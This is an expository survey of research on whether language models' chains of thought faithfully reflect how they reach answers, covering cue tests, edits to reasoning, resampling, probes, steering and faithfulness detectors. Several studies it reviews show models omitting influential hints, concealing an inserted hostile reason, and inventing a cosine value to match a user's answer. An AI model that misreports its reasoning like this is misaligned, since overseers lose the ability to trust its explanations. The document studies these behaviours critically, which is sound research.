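In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a professor's opinion can influence reasoning that never mentions it. They chose 40 questions on which the professor's suggestion of a wrong answer made a version of R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the suggestion from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that chain and had it finish the answer 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first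 three, and so on.

The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the cued answer, even though its prompt no longer mentioned a professor. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The cue seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to bring up next and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in these texts, appeared 30% less often when the model had the cue. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as genuine but biased. They selected questions on which the cue worked, so the result doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

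These experiments are strong evidence that the steps in a chain of thought can carry a decisive cue's influence to the answer even when they don't mention the cue. But the text still doesn't explain why the model answered C. Without the mention of the professor, the model would probably have recalled other facts and answered something else, and a reader can't learn that from the chemistry in the text. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission well either, since naming the professor takes one short sentence, and Anthropic found that the chains omitting a hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

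A cue test can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not that the reasons it gives are invented. Luo and colleagues deal with the omissions by changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second model deletes everything from the question that the explanation doesn't credit, and the first model answers what is left. If the explanation doesn't credit the professor's opinion, for example, the second model deletes it, so it can't affect the new answer. With this method, the correlation between how much each part of the prompt affected Qwen3.5-9B's answer and how often the explanations credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87. The method depends on the second model identifying everything the explanation left out. It also can't delete an influence that was never in the question as a separate fact, such as a general tendency to answer no.

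## Model tests that alter the written reasoning

Luo and colleagues edit the question, but other tests keep the question fixed and edit the chain of thought. The researcher replaces the chain $c$ with an altered version $c'$ and compares the model's original answer with one drawn from $M(\cdot \mid x, c')$. If the answer changes by more than chance would explain, it depended on something in the text. If it stays the same, the model may not have used the text, although there are other explanations. Nobody could run this test on the engineer's rationale, because she writes it after she has her number.

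### Four early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning in four ways. They used a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences each.

In the first test, the researchers gave the model only the first sentence of its reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose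 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The first two columns give the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
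| Choosing how a text continues | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer however its written reasoning was altered, but on algebra questions its answer often changed. An answer that depends on the written reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate. On the logic problems, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it made wrong answers correct.

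The mistake test can also miss reasoning that the model did use. Since the model writes the rest of the chain after the mistake, it may correct the mistake and reach its original answer. The test would count this as ignoring the text, even though the correction depended on the text.

The other two tests examine which properties of the text help. In one, a second model reworded the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the sentences, not in a pattern of wording or punctuation that a reader would miss. In the other, the researchers replaced the chain with a row of dots. The model then had more tokens to process before answering, but its accuracy didn't improve, so extra computation alone doesn't explain why chains of thought help. Zaman and Srivastava adapted this test for their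 small models, using a single ellipsis because they had found repeated dots less reliable.

When Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight task sets. On addition problems, answers depended less on the written reasoning for larger models and easier problems. The researchers suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. They acknowledge that they could not independently check how the model really reached its answers.

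Results from newer models are less clear. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four of them on 100 school maths problems, with and without written reasoning. The answers given with and without reasoning differed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89%. Taking more samples should make an average steadier, not triple it, so there was probably a measurement error.

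### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single sentences from the step-by-step replies of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6-R only 1.7% of the time. They call such reasoning "decorative".

One of their examples shows why that word may be too strong. A 61-year-old man had a catheter threaded into his heart two weeks ago. He now has mottled skin on his feet, a kidney injury and a raised count of one type of white blood cell. The model concludes that cholesterol has broken loose and blocked small blood vessels. Deleting the sentence about the white cells may well leave the answer unchanged, because the other findings support the same diagnosis. The sentence could still have contributed to the answer, just as each of the engineer's ten reasons contributed to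 her 20% although none mattered much alone.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain figures as low as theirs, but their argument gets an inequality backwards. They argue that if a model has $k$ separate routes to an answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them. GPT-5.4 changed its answer only 0.1% of the time when judging whether reviews were positive, which by their reasoning would require at least 1,000 routes. If the rate can be at most $1/k$, however, a rate of 0.1% means that there are at most 1,000 routes. Two routes would be enough to explain the low rate, since deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

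The model may also restore what the researcher deleted. Basu and Chakraborty's prompt still contained the question and all the other steps, so the model could read the white cell count again in the patient description. *Thought Branches* reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea later in the chain after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must intervene to keep an idea out. They also use a second measure of importance, which compares the original chain only with chains in which the idea never returns.

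The study's high figures are harder to trust than its low ones. Deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time on the reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to its training by reinforcement learning. In a companion test, they showed o4-mini the review with only one of its reasoning steps, and it gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched that answer half the time. Many of the replies therefore probably contained no answer that the researchers' program could read, and the program would have counted those as changed answers. Correcting an earlier fault in that program lowered Claude's figure for sorting news stories from 73% to 3.5%. The 1.7% on medical questions is less likely to be affected by this problem, because an answer has to be readable to match the original.

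### Starting again from the same point

Macar and colleagues used resampling to trace the professor's influence. In this method, the researcher has the model finish its chain of reasoning many times from one point, then many times from the end of the next step, and compares how often it reaches each answer. This avoids giving the model a text with part of the reasoning removed.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use the difference as their measure of a step's importance. Let $s$ be the question and the chain so far, and let $a$ be the next step. If $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the model's original final answer from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance once the model has written $a$, the importance of the step is

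$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this quantity the advantage. In one chain of thought about a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and would check. Its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, didn't change. Later, it wrote in very similar words that it might have given one point the wrong coordinates. This time it found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

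These chances are estimates from 50 runs at each point. When the true chance is 52%, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so many small rises and falls are noise. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps, and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points. In one set of chains from the smallest model they studied, Qwen3-1.7B with its long chain of thought switched off, only 1.8% of steps met this standard.

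A step can score zero even when the answer depends on it. The measure compares the step with whatever the model would otherwise have written, which might have been much the same. Suppose the engineer looks up the base rate every time she makes an estimate. If we could restart her morning 50 times from just before she opened the file, she would look up the base rate and finish at 20% every time. Opening the file would score zero, even though her estimate depended on what was in it. Du and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a logic problem in which the model reliably works out a necessary part.

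This matters for another of their findings. They estimated the chance of a correct answer throughout each chain. When Qwen3-1.7B used its long chain of thought, this chance stayed above 50% from start to finish in 61% of chains, up from 24%. They conclude that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But for each estimate, the model reasoned to the end before answering. The result therefore shows that the model reliably solved those problems when it could write out its reasoning, and it might have needed to do so every time.

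### Plans and calculations

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had already used resampling to compare kinds of sentence. They studied 20 chains of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences, that a smaller model trained on R1's output wrote for ten maths problems. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time.

Researchers first interrupted a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately, 100 times per sentence. Sentences that carried out calculations changed the answers most. The researchers then let the model continue to the end, again 100 times per sentence, and compared runs that kept a sentence with runs in which the model wrote something different in its place. In this second test, sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work mattered most.

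One of their problems shows how both results can be true. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first pursued 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Suppose the model then decides to check by converting the number to decimal. If we force an answer right after that decision, the answer may still be 20, since only the arithmetic will change it. But once the model has made the decision, it will usually do the arithmetic, so resampling attributes the correction to the decision.

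Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of a sentence by the distance between two distributions of answers. If $p'(y)$ is the chance of answer $y$ when the model writes something different instead, and $p(y)$ is the chance when it writes the sentence, the distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p'(y) \ln \frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers. A sentence that raises the chance of the correct one from 52% to 94% scores 0.69, and one that lowers it from 94% to 52% scores 0.43. Both scores are positive, so you can't tell from the score whether the sentence helped. Du and colleagues' measure would give +0.42 for the first sentence and −0.42 for the second.

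The older measure also has an advantage, because it leaves out runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning. For the engineer, it would use only the mornings when she did something other than look up the base rate, so it could show that the lookup mattered. But if she looked it up on 49 mornings out of 50, the measure would rest on a single morning. Du and colleagues make this objection about chains in which the model nearly always writes the same thing.

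In both studies, moments of doubt and correction often mattered. The results differ on calculations. In Du and colleagues' study, calculations were among the steps that mattered most often when Qwen3-1.7B used its long chain of thought and answered correctly.

### Judging importance from the text

To test whether the important steps can be found just by reading, Du and colleagues asked language models to rate the importance of every step in chains that Qwen3-1.7B had written without its long chain of thought. The best judge did better than chance, but reached only about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the estimates allowed on one set of problems, and about a sixth on another.

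Training the judges on examples helped, mostly with chains that ended in a wrong answer. On the first set of problems, 55% to 60% of the steps that trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% for those chains were consequential, close to the highest possible share of about 61%. For chains that ended in a correct answer, the share was only 8% to 16%, when 72% was possible. Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong chain is often the one that gives the answer, which makes it easier to spot.

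So a reader who picks out a sentence in a successful chain as the place where the model worked out the answer will usually be wrong. But this doesn't show that the sentences misdescribe the reasoning. Importance, as Du and colleagues define it, depends on what else the model might have written, which the text doesn't show. A reader of the geometry problem could learn from the text that the model had found a sign error, but not how likely it was to find the error anyway.

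Chains were more likely to have a consequential step when the problems were harder. With the long chain of thought off, almost every chain on problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, had at least one. The proportion was lower on school maths problems, where the model usually reached the same answer whichever way its reasoning went. Adding a cue also lowered the proportion. When Qwen3-1.7B used its long chain of thought to judge 100 moral disputes, 58% of its chains had a consequential step, but only 15% did after the researchers added a sentence favouring one side.

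### Inserting a reason

A researcher can also add reasoning that the model didn't write. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had one item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then put a first-person sentence at the start of the chain of thought telling the model to leave that item out. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave a hostile reason, such as that he was human and the model hated humans.

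The effect was large across 45,000 lists, a third of which had no insertion. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lists with the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
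| Lists with the item, hostile reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Replies disclosing the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Replies disclosing the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The top half of the table shows that text in a chain of thought can determine an answer, but not that a model's own reasoning usually does. The inserted sentence was in effect an instruction, and in a case study R1 also followed a similar instruction in the user's message. When the instruction to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents came from the user, R1 readily cited it in its explanation. When the instruction was in R1's chain of thought, the explanation was instead that R1 had chosen presidents to illustrate themes such as expansion.

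The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists with an insertion. If they asked it every time, they sometimes asked a model to explain an omission it hadn't made. For R1, leaving out those cases could raise disclosure of the plausible reason from 35% to at most 63%, but of the hostile reason only from 5% to 7%.

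Qwen3-235B, at least, could probably see the inserted sentence when it answered the follow-up. Chat software often drops earlier reasoning from a conversation, and a model without it could only guess. But Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason 71% of the time, too often for guessing to be a likely explanation, and one reply described an angry instruction in the model's private reasoning. Lack of access is therefore a poor explanation for its much lower rate with hostile reasons. Developers train chatbots to be polite, which may make them unlikely to tell a user that they hate humans, even when that is the accurate answer.

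A model can therefore use its chain of thought to reach an answer and later explain that answer incorrectly. The later explanation is more like an expert's rationale than the chain of thought is, since experts also give their rationales after reaching a conclusion, when someone asks why. The people who explained their preference for a photograph they had rejected were in a similar position, except that they had no written record of their thoughts to consult. When a reader has both the chain of thought and the later explanation, the chain is usually better evidence of how the model reached its answer.

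### Working memory or report

Levy and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Du and colleagues, argue that a chain of thought is better understood as a computational state the model stores in text than as something written to inform a reader. On this view, it is more like the figures the engineer scribbles on an envelope while working out an estimate than the rationale she later gives the panel. She needs the figures to finish the sum, but leaves out anything she can remember or see.

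Viewing the written reasoning as working memory explains much of the evidence. A model adding sixteen numbers benefits from writing down each subtotal because later steps use it. It doesn't need to write down that a professor favours option C, because it can still read that in the question while it answers. So a model can record all its arithmetic and leave out the professor's opinion without any tendency to conceal it. This view also explains the effect of inserted reasons, because the model builds its next step on whatever is in its working memory, whoever put it there.

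But working memory can also be informative. Someone who finds the engineer's envelope can learn a lot about how she reached 20%, provided the figures mean what they appear to mean. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is some evidence that one model's written steps meant what they appeared to mean in 2023, because its accuracy held up when another model reworded them. The tested model wrote about four sentences at a time, and developers have since trained models to write far longer chains, so the result may not apply to newer models.

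The view also fits Anthropic's suggestion that models may reveal more of their reasoning on tasks they can't do without writing it out. Du and colleagues cite a similar finding from Emmons and colleagues (2025), that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The test results in this section mostly fit this pattern. Answers depended on the written reasoning more for algebra than for easy science, and more for long sums than for short ones. Consequential steps were also more common on competition problems than on school maths.

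These results mainly show, though, that answers depend on the written reasoning. Answers also depended on Macar and colleagues' nudged chains, which never mentioned the professor. When a calculation is necessary, a reader can reasonably trust that the subtotals were part of how the model got its answer, but she may still not know why it chose that method or stopped checking when it did.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on written steps for the same sums, so a problem that one model can solve only by writing out the steps may be one that a larger successor can solve without them. The successor may still write out every step, and its chain of thought could be identical to the earlier model's.

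## Measurements inside the model

If two models write identical chains of thought but only one depends on the written steps, the difference must lie inside the models. A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in each of dozens of layers. Anyone running an open-weight model can save all the activations and change them while the model runs.

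To find out what activations mean, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model's answer is predictable before it starts reasoning. She saves the activations at that point for several hundred yes-or-no questions and records the model's eventual answers. She then uses logistic regression, the method that recovered the engineer's weights, to find how much weight to give each activation when predicting those answers. Finally, she tests the probe on new questions. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random question the model answered "yes" higher than a random question it answered "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

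A probe's high score shows that information about the answer is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the engineer gives higher estimates for stations on flood plains and also knows every site's postcode. Someone who could read the postcodes in her memory could predict her estimates fairly well, because postcodes indicate location, even though she never considers them. A probe may similarly detect a feature of the question that correlates with the answer but that the model doesn't use to produce it.

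To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, changing the activations and seeing whether the answer follows. One common method, called steering, takes the average activations before a "yes" and before a "no", and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ while the model works:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}})$$

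Researchers can also replace one piece of information with another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity representing California, it answered "Sacramento". If the information about Texas had been present but unused, like the postcodes, replacing it should have made no difference.

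### An addition and its explanation

Individual numbers inside a model usually contribute to many unrelated calculations, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute model that approximates Claude's calculations with 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 9. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting diagrams by intervening in Claude itself.

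For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other route finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

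When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, and the description is partly accurate, since Claude did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the diagram shows no carrying, because the rough estimate makes it unnecessary. The researchers found the same features at work when they posed the sum in conversation, so the change of format doesn't explain why Claude's description differs from the diagram.

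Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain their behaviour from shared theories instead of remembering its causes. The evidence about Claude is more direct, since nobody could observe what rule the stocking shoppers were following. But Claude gave its answer in one word and explained it only afterwards, so its explanation is like an expert's rationale. If Claude had written out the carrying first, it might have used those digits to reach the answer.

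Claude also uses the last-digit route outside arithmetic questions. To predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it effectively has to add 36 to 1959, and the same feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Working backwards from an answer

In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, and then multiplied by 5 to get 4.

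The diagram shows that the 0.8 came from the user's answer. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups of features made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, Claude calculated it and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

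The text is misleading because Claude chose the 0.8 to make the multiplication come out right. Checking the figure for accuracy would not have revealed this. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so the invented figure is a fair approximation, and the written multiplication from 0.8 to 4 is correct.

These cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they reported were successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem. Their method doesn't show why Claude paid attention to the suggested answer.

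### Reasoning after the answer is available

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a related mismatch in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, pooling them across tokens because single-token probes did little better than chance. They interrupted the model and made it choose an answer. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge whether the first model had settled on an answer. Du and colleagues' resampling, by contrast, lets the model finish reasoning before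 it answers.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the reader could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The table shows the difference in improvement per step between the reader and the two measures taken inside the model, the probe and the forced answers. A figure near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it.

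| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On harder questions, the mismatch almost disappears for R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it. Model size also matters. In smaller models trained on R1's output, the final answer to an MMLU-Redux question was harder to predict at the start, and in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance.

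Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps reasoning without revealing how confident it already is. In one case, the probe predicted R1's answer about the meaning of "New World Order" with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

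"Performative" may be too strong, because an engineer who is 90% sure of a figure can still sincerely check it, even if the check usually won't change her mind. The reader was also supposed to give no answer until the text reached one, so a chain that weighed the options fairly would count as concealing a preference. Much of the later text was unnecessary, however. When the researchers stopped R1 on MMLU-Redux questions as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

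The text still contained some evidence of how settled the answer was. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe started at least 90% confident and stayed there. These chains had 0.020 moments of doubt, backtracking or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one is weaker than that. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether these moments came before or after the probe's confidence changed.

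### Decisions readable before reasoning

An AI agent often has to decide whether to use a tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could predict this decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. They trained the probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

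This doesn't show that the model had already decided. Some requests came with no suitable tool, and a probe that detected only this would predict most refusals to call one. Similarly, someone who has read the engineer's evidence file could guess, before she has thought about it, that her estimate will be below 50%. The early predictions matched those from the end of the reasoning just over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may also have changed some decisions.

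The researchers therefore steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

| | When2Call, call suppressed | When2Call, call induced | BFCL, call suppressed | BFCL, call induced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
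| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false questions, changed no decisions. The probe's direction therefore affects the choice, though much less reliably than one might expect from the probe's scores. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on which tool a model calls. Across eight models, steering switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs.

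When steering changed a decision, the written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Two language models also read the texts in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool on When2Call. They agreed about 58 of these calls, and in 53 of the 58 they judged that the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes.

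Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that models can decide first and rationalise afterwards. But they kept steering while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made beforehand. Their comparison also suggests that the written reasoning influenced the decisions. Steering changed far fewer decisions with reasoning switched off, except when suppressing calls on BFCL, but it should have been about as effective if the decisions had been fixed before the text began. Steering may have biased each step of the reasoning, much as the professor's opinion did in the experiments on nudged reasoning, or it may have had more effect with reasoning on simply because there were more tokens to steer.

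### Early answers that can still change

Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare easy and hard requests. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make a rough comparison in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models that had not been trained as reasoning models. They gave the models four kinds of yes-or-no questions and used probes just before the reasoning started to try to predict each final answer.

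The probes' scores ranged from 0.988 to 1.000 on spotting anachronisms and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems. Written reasoning generally helped most on logic. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. As with R1, answers were easier to predict in advance when the model had less need for written reasoning.

The models had an answer available without written reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still change it, even when the probe's score was nearly perfect. Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when Cox and colleagues replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task.

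Steering changed the model's answers more often than equally large changes in random directions did. Sometimes the model then invented a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. An invented premise may have helped produce the wrong answer, since the conclusion depended on it, but true premises that supported the other answer can't have. However, Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered the model while it wrote the answer, so they may have changed its final words directly.

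They had much less success with the one reasoning model they tried. Probes could predict its answers to some extent, but steering seldom changed them. Either the information the probes read had little influence on the answer, like the engineer's postcodes, or the steering was too weak to reveal its influence.

### Reading activations as words

A probe answers only the question its trainer had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that they dispose the model to write. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain how it works. For each layer $\ell$, the lens measures how a tiny change to the activations $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ would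 alter the final layer $L$ at that token and later ones, averaged over a large sample of ordinary text:

$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{L,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a new set of activations by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ estimates their effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then converts this estimate into a probability for every word or piece of a word. In the Dallas example, the lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers even though the model never writes it. The words describe what the activations would tend to make the model write. They aren't a report by the model about itself, and they don't meet the conditions for introspection discussed earlier. Because the lens relies on an average over ordinary text, its results could be wrong for activations that work differently in an unusual context.

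Wang and colleagues used the lens to build a detector of unfaithful reasoning. They took pairs of reasoning chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and measured how their activations differed at each layer and at each of five stages of the chain. The lens turned these differences into words such as "provided", "statement" and "assess". The detector measures how strongly a new chain's activations point towards such words and how this changes across layers and stages, then combines these measurements using logistic regression.

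They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the detector averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those from Llama-3.1-8B. The best earlier methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. The detector did best on a dataset called BonaFide, at 0.852 and 0.884, and worst on biomedical questions, at 0.641 and 0.621.

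But most of the activations came from models that had not written the chains. Ten other models had produced the BonaFide chains, and the researchers recorded activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as they processed the finished texts. This is like scanning a colleague's brain while he reads the engineer's rationale. The scan might reveal something about the text that he couldn't put into words, but it can't measure what happened in the engineer's brain when she chose 20%.

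### Where the labels come from

Training and scoring a detector requires chains labeled as faithful or unfaithful, and Wang and colleagues used two kinds of label. In BonaFide, each question comes with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the dataset includes only chains that reached that answer. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it omits the hint or credits an invented source. By this definition, 87.5% of the 1,016 chains are unfaithful. The other four datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, for which expert annotators judged the chains.

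A detector trained on these labels inherits their definition of faithfulness. Suppose 100 chains give the answer suggested by a hint without mentioning the hint, and 20 of them would have reached that answer anyway. A test that checks only for a mention labels all 100 unfaithful. A detector that recognised those 20 would be marked wrong on them, while one that only checked for a mention would get all 100 right. On BonaFide, words such as "provided" may help the detector because they are associated with texts that mention a hint.

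Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to the annotators' labels, since people who grade an explanation by reading it may be judging whether it is plausible. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but that could mean only that they share the same idea of what good reasoning looks like.

Testing the detector on new datasets helps only if the new labels have a different basis. Wang and colleagues trained it on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested it on the others, where it kept 88% to 90% of its usual score, or about 0.65. That is still above guessing, but the annotators had labelled all the parts. Training the detector on chains labelled by experiments inside the models that wrote them would be a more demanding test.

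### What interventions add

Interventions partly avoid this circularity, because researchers can measure their effect on the model's output without agreeing on a definition of faithfulness. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the suggested 4, Claude became less likely to write 0.8, which showed that the hint had influenced its reasoning without anyone having to grade that reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues only had to check whether the model had called a tool.

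Measurements inside the model still require interpretation. Someone has to decide that a feature represents division by 5, and then compare the diagram with the written reasoning to judge whether the text is misleading. Steering with a large change can also disrupt the model in general. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, even random changes altered many answers, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions would change about half of them. Steering may also give a direction more influence than it has when the model works normally, so even if steering changes the answer, that direction may not be what usually produces it.

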